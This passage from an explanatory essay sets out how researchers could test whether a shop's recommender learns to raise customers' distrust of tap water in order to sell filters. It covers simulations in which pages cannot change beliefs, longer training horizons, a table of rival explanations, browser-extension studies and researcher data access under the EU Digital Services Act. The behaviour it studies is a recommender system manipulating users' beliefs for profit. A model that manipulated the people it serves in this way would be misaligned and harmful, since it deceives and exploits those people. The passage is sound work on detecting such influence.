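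The researchers train the same recommender many times in each copy and test the resulting policies on the same simulated customers. Suppose that policies from the ordinary copy show the article to 6% of customers, and policies from the altered copy show it to 1%. The 5-point difference comes from the article's effect on beliefs. If both figures are 6%, the system would have shown the article regardless of that effect.

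The result depends heavily on how well the model recovers beliefs that nobody has observed. Carroll and colleagues assumed a choice rule in which the chance of a user picking an item depends on how common it is on the page and rises exponentially with its appeal. They found that a wrong rule also predicted users' choices less accurately. A company can check those predictions against its own records, so it can discard some wrong rules without observing anyone's beliefs.

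However, a model could predict filter sales well even if it wrongly attributed purchases made out of worry to a taste for gadgets, because identical records can have different causes, as with the students Alice and Bob. Researchers should therefore survey a random sample of customers repeatedly and fit the model to their answers as well as their purchases. The records should also come from several different recommenders, ideally including one that shows pages at random. Otherwise the model's predictions of how people respond to pages they have never seen would be guesses.

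Researchers need two further checks to connect the simulation to the real shop. A policy trained in the ordinary copy should behave much like the deployed one; otherwise the comparison describes only the simulation. If staff chose the deployed version after a six-month test, the simulation also has to include that choice.

### Patterns that favour other explanations

| Explanation | Beliefs of everyone originally assigned | Longer training horizon | Training where pages cannot change beliefs |
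|---|---|---|---|
| Influence as a means, with a delayed payoff | Change | Larger change, unless later filter sales earn no reward | Article appears less often |
| Influence as a by-product | Change | No larger change, or a change unrelated to later filter sales | Article appears as often |
| Change of audience | No change, although the remaining customers hold different beliefs | Departures may rise or fall | Article appears as often |
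| Matching to existing taste | No change, although people who were already worried see the article more | Better matching, with no change in beliefs | Article appears as often |

In real shops, a recommender may both send the article mainly to people who already worry and make them slightly more worried. The survey taken before the experiment separates these two effects because it records who was worried before the recommender chose anything for them.

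A precise enough null result at any link would count against the full claim for that belief in that shop. The most informative negative result would come from a shop that passed the earlier tests, where the recommender raises distrust, distrust sells filters, and the yearly system finds the limescale guide. If distrust were still no higher with a longer horizon, and the article appeared just as often in the altered simulation, the shop would be profiting from distrust that its recommender had not learned to cause for profit.

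### What outsiders can test

Researchers can do part of this without the shop's help. A browser extension can hide or reorder products on a customer's screen, as one did with posts in the feed experiments, and record what she sees. Surveys would show whether the altered pages change her beliefs. If participants share their order histories, researchers can also run the test with the posted water results.

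Recruiting enough people for these studies is hard. Even the largest extension experiment, with 9,386 people, had far too few to detect an effect of 0.02. A desktop extension would also miss purchases made in the shop's phone app, unless the order history includes them.

A browser extension changes the page after the recommender chooses what to show, so it cannot change what the recommender learns from. Only the company can train versions with different time horizons and assign millions of customers to them. The company also holds the complete record of what each customer saw, the results of its past tests and the training code that a faithful simulation would need.

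### What Article 40 had opened by late 2026

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to share data with researchers. The imagined shop is large enough that it would qualify. The services covered include the retailers AliExpress, Temu, Shein and Zalando (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*), and in August 2026 the European Commission added ChatGPT as a search engine.

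The law gives researchers two routes to data. Article 40(12) covers public data, which for a shop would include listings and reviews. Researchers could use these to check whether sellers add more warnings about lead over time, but not to find out who saw the warnings or believed them. Article 40(4) covers internal data and requires approval from a national regulator. According to Alliancy's *DSA, EHDS*, a Commission official said at a Paris meeting in November 2026 that this route includes data on individuals' exposure to content and the results of algorithm tests, which researchers had never been able to obtain.

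If a shop had already assigned customers at random to two recommenders for six months and kept a record of who got which, a pollster could survey people from both groups. This would test for influence on beliefs without a new experiment, but there would be no survey from before the customers were assigned, and the shop would need a lawful way to link customers to their answers.

The internal route has been slow. The application portal opened on 28 October 2025. DSA Observatory's *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026) describes a research team that requested TikTok data the same day. The Irish regulator rejected the request on 19 February 2026 because it failed five of seven conditions, including proof that the team members were vetted researchers and independent of commercial interests. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports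 that regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May, mostly for social media data. They had still approved none by mid-September, according to a conference talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS, reported in Bruns's *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026).

Applicants have to request records that they can only guess exist. Platforms must publish catalogues of their internal data, but Bruns's report calls these underdeveloped and highly superficial. The research must also concern a "systemic risk", such as harm to elections, fundamental rights or minors. A team studying water filters would have to argue that false beliefs about health, spread by a shop with 50 million customers, are such a risk.

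Access to public data has advanced further, at least formally. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for making such data too hard to obtain. In July 2026 it accepted X's plan to provide free access and stop prohibiting eligible researchers from collecting public data automatically. X has six months to carry this out, according to the Brussels Times' *EU accepts X's overhaul plan but flags critical gaps in compliance*. Past experience is discouraging, because X had granted direct access to none of the applicants on a public tracker, according to *X's Data Access Remedies* (Samuel, 2026).

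Even with approval, researchers would depend on the company to produce accurate records. The Commission official in Paris acknowledged this problem and suggested checking the records against advertising registers, transparency reports and court documents. Researchers could also compare the shop's exposure records with what a browser extension captured on consenting customers' screens. Article 40 gives researchers access to data but doesn't let them choose what a recommender trains on, so the experiment with different horizons would still need the shop's cooperation.
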